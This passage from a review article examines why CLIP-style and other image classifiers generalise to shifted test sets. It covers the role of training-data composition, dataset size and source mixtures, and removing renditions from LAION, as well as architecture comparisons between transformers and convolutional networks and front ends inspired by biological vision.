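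To isolate the effect of language, the researchers needed pictures with both class labels and real captions. ImageNet's standard release has no captions, but many of its photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an older release listed the web addresses of 14.2 million images. The researchers selected the 642,147 Flickr images that belonged to the 1,000 standard classes and retrieved each one's title, description and tags from Flickr. They then removed images that were not in the standard training set and texts that contained profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs with their original text and class labels. One photograph of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night". For 94% of the photographs, the text includes the name of the class.

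The group trained one ResNet-50 to match these photographs with their captions, as in CLIP, and others to predict the class labels. The caption-trained network was much less accurate, so a fair comparison needs label-trained networks with similar ordinary accuracy. The appendix includes some that the group trained on smaller parts of the dataset. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Artworks (ImageNet-R) | Sketches | ObjectNet |
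|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 10% of the photographs | 12.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Labels, 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

On ImageNet, the caption-trained network scored between the networks trained on 30% and 40% of the labelled photographs. It also scored between them on ImageNetV2 and artworks, but below both on sketches and above both on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses. Captions therefore gave no consistent advantage when the photographs were the same.

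Half a million captions might be too few to teach a network much about language. To check this, the group trained a new image-processing half to work with the text-processing half of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images. ImageNet accuracy rose to as much as 38.3%, but effective robustness did not rise.

CLIP also uses language when it is tested. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and the wording affects the score. In more than a hundred experiments, the group varied the class names and the phrases, and sometimes surrounded the class name with random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ordinary accuracy. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses has the same effect.

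The contrastive loss did not explain the gains either, since several networks trained on ImageNet photographs with contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

The last experiment of this kind removed nearly all the language and kept the web images. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR, one of the self-supervised methods in the 2021 comparison. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class, discarded the text and trained the transformer further with the matched classes as rough labels. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model with the same type of image network, trained on all the captions,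 reached 37.9% and 19.9%.

The paper mostly plots effective robustness rather than tabulating it, but the published accuracies allow an estimate. Label-trained networks from the ImageNet-Captions experiment scored 33.8% and 41.2% on ImageNet and averaged 13.3% and 17.0% on the four shifted tests in the table. That trend predicts averages of about 14% and 15% at the ImageNet accuracies of the two YFCC models. Both models scored about 4.5 points higher than predicted, if their averages cover the same four tests. The comparison is rough because the YFCC models were transformers and the others were ResNets.

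Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training distribution and that the other factors contribute little or nothing. Their experiments are strong evidence against language supervision and the contrastive loss as explanations, but weaker evidence about what makes a training distribution good. The group attributed the gains to more diverse images, but YFCC differs from ImageNet in many other ways. The models trained on YFCC, like other web-trained models, may also owe some of their advantage to having specialised less in ImageNet.

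The data experiments did not test architecture, because OpenAI had already found that it made no difference to the robustness of its CLIP models. This finding seems to conflict with the 2021 comparison, in which a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 did very badly. But the 2021 tests were mostly artificial distortions and measured accuracy directly, whereas OpenAI used natural shifts and subtracted the accuracy predicted from a model's performance on ordinary images. The data experiments therefore do not explain why CLIP's errors resembled people's in the laboratory.

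### More images of the same kind

Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size mainly by citing the earlier surveys, in which Taori, Miller and their colleagues trained networks on random parts of a dataset and found that effective robustness stayed the same. More data can still greatly improve OOD accuracy. In the table above, ten times as many labelled photographs raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 10.0% to 40.0% and on sketches from 1.0% to 10.8%. These gains do not count as effective robustness because accuracy on ordinary photographs rose as well.

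The 2021 comparison's claim that more data makes networks more robust therefore needs qualifying. To do better under a shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts, a network usually needs different kinds of images, not just more of the same kind. The larger datasets in the 2021 comparison had both more images and different kinds of images, and its scores do not show how much each contributed.

A mathematical model in Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, shows how this can happen. As in Miller and colleagues' model, there are two classes, and each picture is a point scattered around the centre of its class. Let θ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ the directions that separate them in the ordinary and shifted tests. In each test, ρ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the scatter. A linear classifier that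 learns from *n* examples then has the accuracies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_i)=s\,\rho_i\cos(\theta_i,\theta),\qquad i=1,2,$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit scale from the earlier surveys and *s* is a number that grows with *n* and also depends on the training method. Because *s* is the same for both tests, it cancels when one accuracy is divided by the other:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)}=\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}.$$

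Suppose this ratio is 0.5. A classifier with 84% ordinary accuracy then reaches 69% under the shift. If more training data raises its ordinary accuracy to 98%, its shifted accuracy rises to 84%, but the ratio is still 0.5. Only training data with a different direction θ can change the ratio.

The model treats each data source as a single direction, so it can't represent a web collection in which a rare kind of image is useful only once there are enough examples of it. Size and composition may interact this way in real collections, because a random sample of a thousand images would contain very few sketches even if their proportion matched that of the whole collection.

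### Mixing sources

Even among web datasets, robustness depends on where the images come from. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images: YFCC from Flickr, LAION and Conceptual Captions from across the web, RedCaps from the discussion site Reddit, WIT from Wikipedia, and pictures from the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. On ImageNetV2, all six produced the same relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. On the other tests they differed, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock gave the most robust models on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on artworks. Wikipedia's images, though carefully curated, did not always give better results than sources with minimal filtering.

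A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's. A model trained on all 30 million images fell on the same line as the 15-million mixture. In the mathematical model, this happens because training on a mixture yields an average of the sources' directions, so the ratio lies between the ratios for the separate sources.

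The group therefore argued that adding data from every available source dilutes the best one. This is true for any single test, but no source was best on all four, so a mixture may still be sensible for someone who doesn't know which shift to expect.

Removing data can help too. LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to discard image-caption pairs that matched poorly, and models trained on the remainder did about as well as the original CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in their linear model, filtering with a more robust classifier always improves the ratio. They did not test whether this effect explains LAION's success.

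### Robustness from 2.4 million images

If composition matters so much, a small dataset with suitable images might match a very large one. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested this on 100 of ImageNet's classes in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. They built a dataset called JANuS from ImageNet, OpenImages (another labelled collection), LAION and YFCC, and labelled more than 50,000 additional photographs for the ImageNet part. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels on 2.4 million of these images was about as robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million.

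Here "robust" means average accuracy on four shifted tests: ImageNetV2, sketches, artworks and ImageNet-A. The table shows the results for ResNet-50s on the 100 classes. Dataset sizes are rounded multiples of the smallest set's size.

| Training data | Images | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same and OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
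| ImageNet, 100 classes, and LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| The larger ImageNet, then the standard one | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that adding data was the most reliable way to improve robustness, but their table supports changing the data's composition at least as well. With 1.2 million training images each, the network trained on JANuS was 15 points more accurate under shift than the one trained on ImageNet, although it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Using ten times as many images, from the larger ImageNet, added only about 3 points.

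Even this comparison does not hold everything else fixed. All the JANuS images show one of the 100 tested classes, but only about a tenth of the images in standard ImageNet do, so the JANuS network was trained on roughly ten times as many relevant images. Those images also came from more sources. Most other steps in the table also add both images and sources.

Although their datasets were small, the networks trained on JANuS made 256 passes over the data, so the one with 2.4 million images processed about 614 million images, counting repeats. The group tested these networks every 32 passes and reported the best result, which makes their scores slightly optimistic.

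The restriction to 100 varied classes also matters. A CLIP ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M was 74.1% accurate on them but only 8.6% accurate on 100 dog breeds. Models seem to learn broad distinctions from web captions much better than fine ones. The laboratory comparisons with people use only broad categories, so a model can match people in them while being very poor at telling similar things apart.

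Architecture also affected accuracy under shift. When trained on the set of 2.4 million images, a small vision transformer averaged 57.6% under shift, compared with 70.2% for the ResNet-50. This conflicts with the strongest reading of Fang and colleagues, that the training distribution explains almost everything, although the transformer was also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

### Removing images that resemble the test

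A web collection might make a model look robust because it contains images very like those in the test. LAION-400M, a public collection similar in size to CLIP's training set, has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test made up of sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Models trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near-duplicate in the collection and 35% of those least like anything in it.

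In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP without such images. They first removed duplicates from LAION, leaving about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing an existing CLIP model's internal representations of them, which reflect both content and style.

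For each test sketch, researchers found the most similar photograph in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph was. This left LAION no closer to the sketches than ImageNet was. If similar training images explained CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet, CLIP should have lost most of that advantage when trained on the pruned data.

The model kept most of its accuracy on sketches after pruning removed 8.3 million images, falling from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to reach only about 14% on sketches. A separate pruning of 5.7 million images reduced accuracy on artworks from 72.9% to 69.5%. When the group pruned for six tests at once, the model still reached 44.1% on sketches and 67.9% on artworks.

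The same study offers evidence against size as the main cause. The group selected the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six tests. A CLIP model trained on these did about as well on the tests as one trained on all 200 million. However, this does not show how to build a good dataset for an unknown shift, because the group used the tests to choose the images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP used the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. But they pointed out a gap in their experiment. They had removed sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left many sketches of other animals and objects.

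### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

To close that gap, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove every rendition from the training data in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Renditions are sketches, paintings, clip art and other images with flat or simplified textures. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. They accepted an image only if the classifier's confidence was above a threshold that gave 98% precision on their validation images. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs and photograph-like images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained both natural images and renditions.

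They then trained CLIP models with the same design on sets of 57 million images. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the cleaned tests.

| Training set of 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million of them replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

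Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions, but about as accurate on photographs. All four rows have the same number of training images, so dataset size cannot explain the difference. The second row is the most informative control because it differs from the first only in the images that the group replaced. LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, such as collages, that a random sample contains.

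The group repeated the comparison between LAION-Natural and random LAION images using training sets of 4 to 45 million images. At every size, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about 40% of the accuracy of the model trained on random images on most tests with renditions. So more photographs improve recognition of drawings, but within this range they do not make up for missing drawings.

A model kept most of its accuracy on sketches in 2023 but lost more than half of it in 2024 because the researchers had removed different kinds of images from the training data. Their sorting programs showed that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left after the 2023 pruning for all six tests, or at least 11 million images, were renditions. A model trained on them could have learned how sketches look from sketches of cats, and how dogs look from photographs, and then recognised a sketch of a dog.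 The model trained on LAION-Natural had almost no chance to learn how sketches look. Good accuracy therefore doesn't require near-copies of the test images, but images in the same general style contribute a great deal.

Much of CLIP's success on renditions comes from coverage, in the learning-theory sense, but this coverage is broad and doesn't require copies of the test images in the training data. The 2024 paper calls the apparent generalisation of web-trained models an "illusion", which is fair for artworks and sketches but too strong as a general description. On the photographic tests ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION, so drawings in the training data cannot explain that part of CLIP's advantage. The score of 17.8% on renditions is also not negligible, because most of the tests have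 hundreds of categories.

Photographs and renditions also made each other more useful as training data. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues held the number of photographs fixed and added renditions, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. A network that has learned what objects look like seems to need relatively few renditions to recognise them in a new style. When the total number of images was fixed, the best overall mixture contained a substantial share of both. The main text gives the best ratio as one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption gives the reverse.

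### Familiar parts in new combinations

To recognise a sketched dog after seeing only photographed dogs and sketched cats, a model must combine an object and a style that it never saw together. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, had already studied a simpler version of this problem with complete control of the data. They asked whether a network that has seen one model of car only from the front and another only from the side can recognise the first car from the side.

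One of their datasets shows six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions, which gives 36 combinations. The network had to name both the vehicle and the direction. The group reserved six combinations for testing, so that every vehicle and every direction occurred in exactly one of them. From the other 30 they built training sets with different numbers of combinations but the same total number of images. A training set of 12,000 images, for example, could have 1,000 images of each of 12 combinations or 400 of each of 30. Every vehicle and every direction occurred equally often in training, so the network had seen all of them before the test, but not in the tested combinations.

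As the number of training combinations increased, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially. Accuracy on new pictures of the familiar combinations fell somewhat, because the network had fewer examples of each. The group found the same pattern with computer-generated street scenes of five car models, and with handwritten digits that varied in size or position. They also checked that the gain did not come merely from training views being closer in angle to the test views. Since the number of images never changed, these results are direct evidence that variety can improve OOD accuracy without a larger dataset.

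To explain the gain, the group examined individual units inside the networks. A unit helps with new combinations if it responds to one vehicle and not to others, and does so from every direction. They measured its selectivity as

$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},$$

where *â* is its average response to its preferred vehicle and *ā* its average response to the others. Its invariance *I* is one minus the difference between its strongest and weakest responses to the preferred vehicle across directions. The group combined the two as √(*SI*). If a unit's average response is 0.8 to buses and 0.2 to other vehicles, its selectivity is 0.6. If its response to buses ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 depending on the direction, its invariance is 0.8 and its combined score about 0.69. Other units can specialise in direction and ignore the vehicle, and the group scored them in the same way.

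Networks whose units specialised more in either vehicle or direction generalised better to unseen combinations of the two. Two separate networks, one for each task, did much better on unseen combinations than one network that shared most of its layers between the tasks. The shared network was slightly better on familiar combinations, so choosing a design by its accuracy on those would have favoured the one that generalised worse.

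The finding that mixing web sources dilutes robustness is compatible with these benefits of variety, because Nguyen and colleagues compared each mixture with the best single source for a particular test, and some of the added images were less useful for that test. By contrast, every combination that Madan and colleagues added separated the vehicle from the direction a little further. The loss from dilution can also be small. In the experiment with LAION-Natural, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered the score on photographs by less than one point and raised the score on renditions by 23 points.

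Madan's later doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), develops the argument that data diversity is a third major factor in OOD generalisation, alongside scale and architecture. One chapter shares its title with *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* (2022), which compared typical internet training images with data closer to what people see. The human-like data showed objects within whole scenes and under many kinds of lighting, materials and viewpoints. Networks that trained on this data and used the surrounding scene generalised better to new lighting, materials and viewpoints, and from computer-generated images to real photographs. Because variety and context both changed, the overall gain cannot be attributed to variety alone.

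*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) brought the two lines of work together by training CLIP models on four kinds of mixture:

- almost only natural images, including all the classes
- natural images and several other styles, but nothing in the test style
- natural images and some of the classes in the test style
- natural images, several other styles and some of the classes in the test style

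For example, a model in the second group that was tested on sketches might have been trained on paintings and clip art but no sketches. Models trained on varied styles generalised better than models trained only on natural images or on fewer styles, so variety can help even when the test style is missing from training. How much of this counts as extrapolation depends on how different the styles are, since a network trained on clip art has already been trained on images with outlines and flat colours.

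### Evidence at larger scales

Most of these datasets are far smaller than those used to train current models. Fang and colleagues used up to 15 million images, Nguyen and colleagues used up to 30 million, and the experiments without renditions used 57 million. The 2023 pruning experiment reached 200 million. By comparison, BASIC, a vision-language model available by 2022, was trained on 6.6 billion images. The main obstacle to larger experiments is the computing power they need. Training one CLIP ResNet-50 on 400 million images took OpenAI 18 days on 592 graphics processors, and an experiment on data composition needs many such runs.

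Two findings give some reason to expect the results to hold for larger datasets. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when shifted accuracy is plotted against ordinary accuracy, public CLIP models trained on 15 million images or fewer fall on the same line as OpenAI's models trained on 400 million. The disadvantage of training without renditions also stayed about the same as the dataset grew fourteenfold. But the largest LAION-Natural set is less than a hundredth the size of BASIC's training set, so a network trained on billions of photographs might extrapolate to drawings better than this trend suggests.

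The experiments also rarely separate dataset size from the amount of training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained every model for 32 passes over its data, so a model with 57 million images also processed about fourteen times as many examples as one with 4 million. A gain from the larger set could come from new images or from longer training. Holding the number of examples processed fixed would help separate these effects, but the smaller set would then need many more repetitions, which can cause overfitting.

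The CLIP experiments measured accuracy on collections of photographs and renditions, but did not compare the models' individual errors with people's. It is still unknown whether changing the composition of the training data also makes a web-trained model's mistakes more human-like.

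## Experiments that change the architecture

Researchers can also reverse the data experiments by keeping the training images fixed and changing the network. For a fair comparison, they also need to keep the training recipe fixed, including the number of passes over the data, the augmentation and the optimiser, which is the rule for turning errors into parameter changes. In the 2021 comparison with people, researchers did not control the recipe, so the transformers' apparent advantage may have come from their training recipes.

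### Published models and their recipes

Several early studies compared published models and found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), for example, a vision transformer correctly classified 28.1% of ImageNet-A, 4.3 times the score of a convolutional network with more parameters and similar training data.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that many such comparisons were unfair, including the one in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. Researchers often compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with 86 million. The training recipes usually differed too. Developers trained transformers with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and with strong data augmentation, without which transformers overfit.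 The standard ResNet-50 recipe included neither.

How researchers prepare the test pictures can matter just as much. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested a ResNet-50 from the BiT family with two preprocessing methods. The model scored 11.0% on ImageNet-A with one and 26.9% with the other, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose only from 74.0% to 80.1%.

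### DeiT-S and ResNet-50

Bai and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters. Both networks were trained on standard ImageNet for 100 passes and reached almost the same accuracy on ordinary images. They first trained each network with its own optimiser and augmentation, then trained the ResNet-50 with all of the transformer's training settings, and finally searched for the combination of settings that worked best for the ResNet-50.

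The table shows the results on three shifted tests. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. Its score measures errors, so lower is better. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
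| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

The transformer did better on all three tests, whichever training recipe the ResNet-50 had. Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe was not the main reason for the difference. But in their results, the best recipe reduced the gap by about a third on ImageNet-A and by more than half on the other two tests, so it mattered more than their conclusion suggests.

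ImageNet-A also puts the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because it contains only images that another ResNet-50 misclassified. The gaps of 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 2.2 on stylised pictures are better evidence that architecture has an effect.

In adversarial robustness, by contrast, the transformer's advantage disappeared when Bai and colleagues changed the ResNet-50's activation function, the simple operation that a network applies to each layer's output. After adversarial training, DeiT-S was right on 35.5% of pictures under a strong attack, compared with 26.4% for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 used the standard function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there. With the transformer's function, a smooth curve called GELU, it also scored 35.5%. The group described this as borrowing from the transformer's recipe, but the activation function is part of a network's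 design. The result therefore shows that a small design change can improve the adversarial robustness of a convolutional network.

Changing the training recipe was enough for the ResNet-50 to outperform DeiT-S against attacks that paste misleading patches onto a picture. The ResNet-50 scored 19.7% without strong augmentation and 52.4% with the best combination of augmentations, while DeiT-S scored 47.7%.

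### The case for attention

Bai and colleagues attributed the remaining advantage to the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures", on the basis of two further experiments.

In the first, they used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's probabilities. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A and had an error of 54.2 on ImageNet-C. A DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 did much better than its teacher, scoring 10.9% on ImageNet-A with an error of 49.3 on ImageNet-C. Each student's robustness was closer to that of networks of the same design than to its teacher's.

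In the second, they built a hybrid by feeding the output of a small ResNet into a small transformer. The hybrid had 21 million parameters, and they trained it with the same recipe as the other two networks. It beat the ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on stylised pictures, but was less robust than DeiT-S.

Both experiments support an effect of architecture, but neither isolates the role of attention. A transformer block also differs from a ResNet block in its activation functions and in how often it rescales its outputs, and the two networks also take in the image differently. The hybrid gained several of these features at once.

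### Moving parts of the transformer into a convolutional network

Some of the same researchers tested these other features in a follow-up, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They transferred three of the features to convolutional networks without adding attention. Their main experiments used the same 300-pass recipe for every network and kept the computation per picture close to that of DeiT-S.

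They started with four modified ResNets that used depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter processes only one channel of the previous layer's output. These networks were about as accurate as DeiT-S on ordinary photographs but did worse on ImageNet-C and stylised pictures. They then changed three things.

**Patch input.** A standard ResNet starts with overlapping filters and a pooling step, which reduce a picture of the usual size to a grid of 56 by 56 positions. The group instead cut the picture into separate patches, as a vision transformer does. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which give a grid of 14 by 14, improved all four modified ResNets on every shifted test but lowered ordinary accuracy by one to two points. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels helped little and raised the error on ImageNet-C for three of the four. The benefit therefore depended on using large patches, possibly because a coarse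 grid leaves the network fewer layers in which to pick up fine texture.

**Larger filters.** The group enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 to as much as 13 by 13 to imitate attention's wider reach. Robustness and ordinary accuracy generally improved, but the gains levelled off at the largest sizes. Depth-wise convolutions kept the extra computation small. Going from 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 usually added 0.3 billion operations to a base of about 4.6 billion, whereas enlarging the filters in a standard ResNet-50 to only 5 by 5 would raise its total from 4.1 to 7.4 billion.

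**Fewer activation and normalisation layers.** A normalisation layer rescales its inputs to a common range. A ResNet block usually has three activation layers and three normalisation layers, more than a transformer block. The group kept only one of each, which improved robustness if the remaining activation layer came after the layer that increases the number of channels. A poorly placed activation layer reduced one network's ordinary accuracy from 79.7% to 67.8%.

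The table shows how these changes affected the modified ResNet that became the most robust. All scores except those for ImageNet-C are accuracies in percent.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet | ImageNet-C (error) | Artworks (ImageNet-R) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Modified ResNet | 79.7 | 12.9 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
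| Modified ResNet, 16 by 16 patches | 77.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 32.0 |
| Modified ResNet, patches and 11 by 11 filters | 78.0 | 17.2 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 31.2 |
| Modified ResNet, fewer layers only | 80.5 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| Modified ResNet, all three changes | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

With all three changes, each of the four networks beat DeiT-S on all four shifted tests. A network therefore doesn't need attention to be as robust as a transformer on these tests. Before the changes, the modified ResNet in the table was already slightly ahead of DeiT-S on artworks and sketches, so the transformer had been ahead only on corruptions and stylised pictures.

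In this network, adding larger filters to the patches helped with artworks but made little difference elsewhere. The final change, using fewer activation and normalisation layers, improved every score.

Because ordinary accuracy hardly changed, these gains count as effective robustness. Miller and colleagues had found no such effect of architecture, but they tested mostly on new photographs and small pictures. An architecture's effect may depend on the type of shift, and it seems to be larger when texture changes.

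The comparison may somewhat overstate the new networks' advantage. Wang and colleagues tried many patch sizes, filter sizes and layer positions on these same tests and combined the ones that worked best, whereas they used DeiT-S as published. This tuning probably doesn't explain all of the margins of about 4 to 7 points on artworks and sketches, but it could explain all of one network's margin of 0.5 on ImageNet-C.

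### Architecture and model size

A larger network of the same design is usually more robust, so a comparison of architectures has to hold size fixed. Bai and colleagues matched the number of parameters, and Wang and colleagues matched the amount of computation. Pinto and colleagues warn that the number of parameters can mislead. For example, ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 are the same large transformer with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. Both have about 305 million parameters, but ViT-L/16 has four times as many patches to process and needs about 61 billion operations per picture instead of 15 billion.

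Bai and colleagues also compared networks that had similar ordinary accuracy after 300 passes through the training data with the transformer's usual recipe. A ResNet-101 reached 80.2%, and DeiT-S, a transformer with half as many parameters, reached 79.9%.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylised ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 8.8 | 50.3 | 9.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
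| ResNet-200 | 82.1 | 23.8 | 40.8 | 13.6 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8 | 27.9 | 38.0 | 17.9 |

Doubling the ResNet's size reduced DeiT-S's lead on ImageNet-A from 10.4 points to 1.6. Extra parameters can therefore make up for much of the difference in architecture on this test. They helped less on stylised pictures, where even the ResNet-200 scored below DeiT-S, although it was more accurate on the other tests.

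Wang and colleagues found that their design changes still worked in networks that used about four times as much computation. Their best large network scored 50.5% on artworks and 37.1% on sketches, compared with 44.7% and 32.0% for DeiT-B, at almost the same ordinary accuracy. But they trained the large convolutional networks with a different recipe, taken from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design features from transformers. The comparison between large networks is therefore less well controlled than the one between smaller networks.

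### Designs based on the visual system

Other researchers took ideas from biology instead of from transformers. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, first compared 30 networks with recordings from the macaque primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual signals. Networks whose internal responses better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more adversarially robust, with a correlation of 0.85.

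They then replaced the first layers of a ResNet-50 with a simulation of this area. The simulation contains 512 filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, in proportions based on measurements of real neurons. Half imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in a particular position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Random noise then varies each response, as in the brain. The filters stay fixed during training, and the rest of the network learns from ImageNet as usual.

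The simulation raised average accuracy under weak and strong adversarial attacks from 16.4% to 51.1%. Accuracy on the corruptions in ImageNet-C rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%, however, and ordinary accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. The noise contributed more to adversarial robustness than any other feature, but it slightly reduced OOD accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points and raised accuracy on corruptions by 1.5 points and on ordinary pictures by 2.6.

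Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) later reported larger gains against corruptions in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They added a simulation of the retina and of the relay station between the eye and the cortex, and trained their networks on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with small pictures. With both simulations, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by 18.1% for a ResNet-18 and 20.7% for a VGG-16, while accuracy on uncorrupted pictures fell by about 4%. These are relative changes, so an 18.1% gain would raise an accuracy of 20% to about 23.6%.

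On Tiny ImageNet, the simulated cortex by itself gave the ResNet-18 a relative gain of 10.3%, but the improvement Dapello and colleagues measured on full ImageNet corresponds to only about 3%. This suggests that the benefit shrinks with larger datasets and larger images. However, the VGG-16 gained only 2.8% on Tiny ImageNet, so the effect also depends on the rest of the network, which complicates that interpretation.

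It is also unclear how closely the filters need to match real neurons. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), drawing the filters' properties from a uniform distribution instead of the biological one reduced networks' accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures by 8.7% in relative terms. The same change reduced accuracy by about 3%, or 1.1 percentage points, in Dapello and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet.

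More recent designs leave the question of scale open. *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images* (2026) describes a network that outperformed LeNet5, a small and much older convolutional network, on handwritten characters and small pictures of clothing partly covered by stripes or grids. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports that a fixed filter, modelled on electrical connections between cells in the retina, made several standard networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are a different kind of test.

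Unlike most image networks, the brain also has many recurrent connections, through which later stages of processing can influence earlier ones. Dapello and colleagues added their simulated cortex to CORnet-S, a recurrent network, and this also improved its adversarial robustness. But the network was recurrent with and without the simulated cortex, so the experiment does not measure the effect of recurrence.

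### Differences within each family

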